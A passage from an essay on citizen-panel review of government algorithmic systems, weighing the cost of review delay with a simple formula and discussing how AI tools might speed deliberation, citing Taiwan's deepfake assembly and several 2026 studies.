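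Agencies can also reduce *t* without shortening the review, because *t* counts only the months by which the review delays the launch. Amsterdam spent about four years developing Smart Check before it piloted the model on real applications. A panel that met while the developers were still testing might have added no time to those four years. But it would have needed to see the test results before the end, and the Participation Council did not see them by then.

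### What the formula leaves out

Under the formula, enough money can outweigh rights. If a system is unlawful, or if it punishes people for belonging to a minority, the monthly savings should not affect the decision. Reviewers should check for these problems first and use the formula only for systems that pass.

It also leaves out who bears the harm. Suppose the £10 million is £2,000 wrongly taken from each of 5,000 people on benefits, while the £200,000 a month is a saving to 30 million taxpayers, or less than a penny each. Adding up the two amounts hides the fact that the claimants might miss their rent. Delay can also be unfair to poor people. If the software would pay claimants sooner, they lose by waiting, and some of them might prefer to take the risk.

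The formula also omits some benefits of reviews, so it tends to understate their value. A panel can improve a system without rejecting it, as in Amsterdam, and developers may fix weak proposals before a panel sees them, as in the West Midlands. Leaving out the cost of the review has the opposite effect. If a review cost £150,000, *p* would have to exceed 12 per cent instead of 10.5.

*H* is easy to overstate as well. It should include only the harm a fault would have done before someone found it anyway. If an agency starts with 200 cases, watches them closely and can reverse every decision, a fault might do very little harm. A short review followed by a cautious start could then be better than a long review, but this depends on the agency noticing the fault and being willing to stop.

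Nobody knows *p* for any real panel, and the agency that wants the system usually supplies the estimates of *B* and *H*. Robodebt's planners would have entered a large figure for *B*, but the public would have lost little from a delay, because much of the expected benefit was money that the government had no right to collect. The panel's technical adviser should therefore make independent estimates and show how much the answer depends on them.

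### Can AI speed up the review itself?

Some of the slow work in a review is clerical, and AI could do it faster. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes software that can translate for participants, explain technical documents in plain language during a session, and sort thousands of comments by theme. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses about a disputed piece of land, which Weinberg thinks no city government could have managed before.

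Taiwan has used online deliberation on a question that led to legislation. In 2024, fraudsters were using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images) in advertisements that cost people millions of dollars. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do. According to *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, Tang's own website, thousands of people volunteered, and a lottery picked a group of 447 that matched the population. They met in 44 online rooms. In another account, Tang says that participants had to convince the other nine people in their group before an idea could advance, and that AI only facilitated.

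Software combined the groups' proposals the same day, and 85 per cent of participants agreed with the result. One measure made platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and parliament later passed a law with support from several parties. Writing up took about four months for the neurotechnology jury, so software could save a lot of time. Tang, who presents the assembly as a success, helped to organise it. The participants were also proposing remedies for a familiar problem and did not have to find a mistake in a supplier's figures.

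Weinberg is enthusiastic but sees a conflict between speed and reflection that better software will not remove. In one of his examples, a government rushes 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours to meet a deadline. It gets a tidy report, but nobody has gone back over the responses to understand why people disagree. In another, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary puts them under "community impact" or omits them. In a consultation on a benefits system, the few omitted comments could come from the people whose claims the software gets wrong. Weinberg also thinks that public bodies lack the staff and rules to buy and check such tools properly, so a small agency might not save any time at first.

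In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) accept that assemblies are slow and costly, but worry that automation could take over the parts that make people better at deciding together. They distinguish uses of AI that replace a human ability from uses that strengthen it. An organiser who feeds a transcript to a language model and tells the group "this is what you said" is replacing the group's own effort to reach a shared view. Some practitioners compare the effect to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their conclusions. The same software may help if it writes a first draft that a facilitator checks and the group then rewrites.

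The paper supports its argument with examples but does not measure whether people's abilities weaken. The distinction also affects the verdict, so it matters even to a welfare agency that wants a sound verdict and does not consider itself responsible for training citizens. In the earlier example of claims in two districts, a summary that left out the appendix on officers' checks would save jurors an hour but remove their only chance of noticing the fault. AI that translates the whole appendix, or answers jurors' questions about it with the page in view, would preserve that chance.

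In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) tested an approach they call "democracy-in-the-loop", which is meant to slow people down. In four workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in late 2024, about 70 people discussed how the European Union should help workers as AI changes the labour market. They could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4 that drew on 30 listed documents, but in the group discussions they had to agree on each question before a facilitator typed it in.

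Having to agree on the wording led people to discuss what they really wanted to know. The chatbot's answers were flat, official-looking policy notes, and participants criticised what these left out. In Kraków, people distrusted government documents as sources, while in Madrid they were more doubtful about the news media. If everyone had chatted privately with the software, they might not have had these arguments.

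The study had no comparison group with unrestricted chatbots, so it does not prove that faster use of AI damages deliberation. The participants included 16 economics students and a roomful of policy professionals, and the evidence comes from field notes and interviews with the facilitators. Some delays came from ordinary software faults and only annoyed people. Still, the rule about shared questions would take a jury little time, and it would stop one confident member from privately collecting answers that nobody else can check.

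So AI is most useful before and after the discussion, for recruiting, translating, transcribing and preparing a first draft that people then correct. Speeding up the discussion itself, when jurors question the agency or listen to someone whom a system has wrongly accused, would save much less time, because it takes up at most 30 hours of a process that lasts months.

### Where the objection still holds

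Some decisions must be made too quickly for any of these answers to work. Limits set in advance help only if somebody anticipated the situation, and in the first days of a new disease or a cyberattack, officials may have to use software that no panel has considered. The most reviewers can do then is set a strict end date for its use and investigate afterwards. Military operations are the clearest case, because an enemy can take advantage of the delay. A defence ministry should still review the software it uses for pay or recruitment.

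The objection also holds for useful systems with moderate risks. If a tool would get disability payments to people six weeks sooner and staff can easily correct its mistakes, it should probably not wait four months for a jury, because the delay would harm the people the review is meant to protect.

Deliberative review is harder for systems that change their own behaviour. Approving a rule works because the rule stays the same between reviews. If an AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and changes them as it learns, what the panel approved may no longer describe what the agent does a month later. An agency could restrict the agent to steps on an approved list. This would make the agent less flexible, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for decisions such as stopping someone's income.

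Deliberative review is most likely to fail because a queue builds up. If a panel can handle 20 systems a year and agencies submit 40, the backlog grows by 20 every year, and after one year a new proposal waits twelve months for its turn. In the invented example, a delay of that length more than doubled the required value of *p*. Agencies would then have good reason to seek exemptions, and ministers to grant them. A government that cannot pay for 40 proper reviews would do better to review the 20 systems that could do the most harm and openly let the others go ahead without review.
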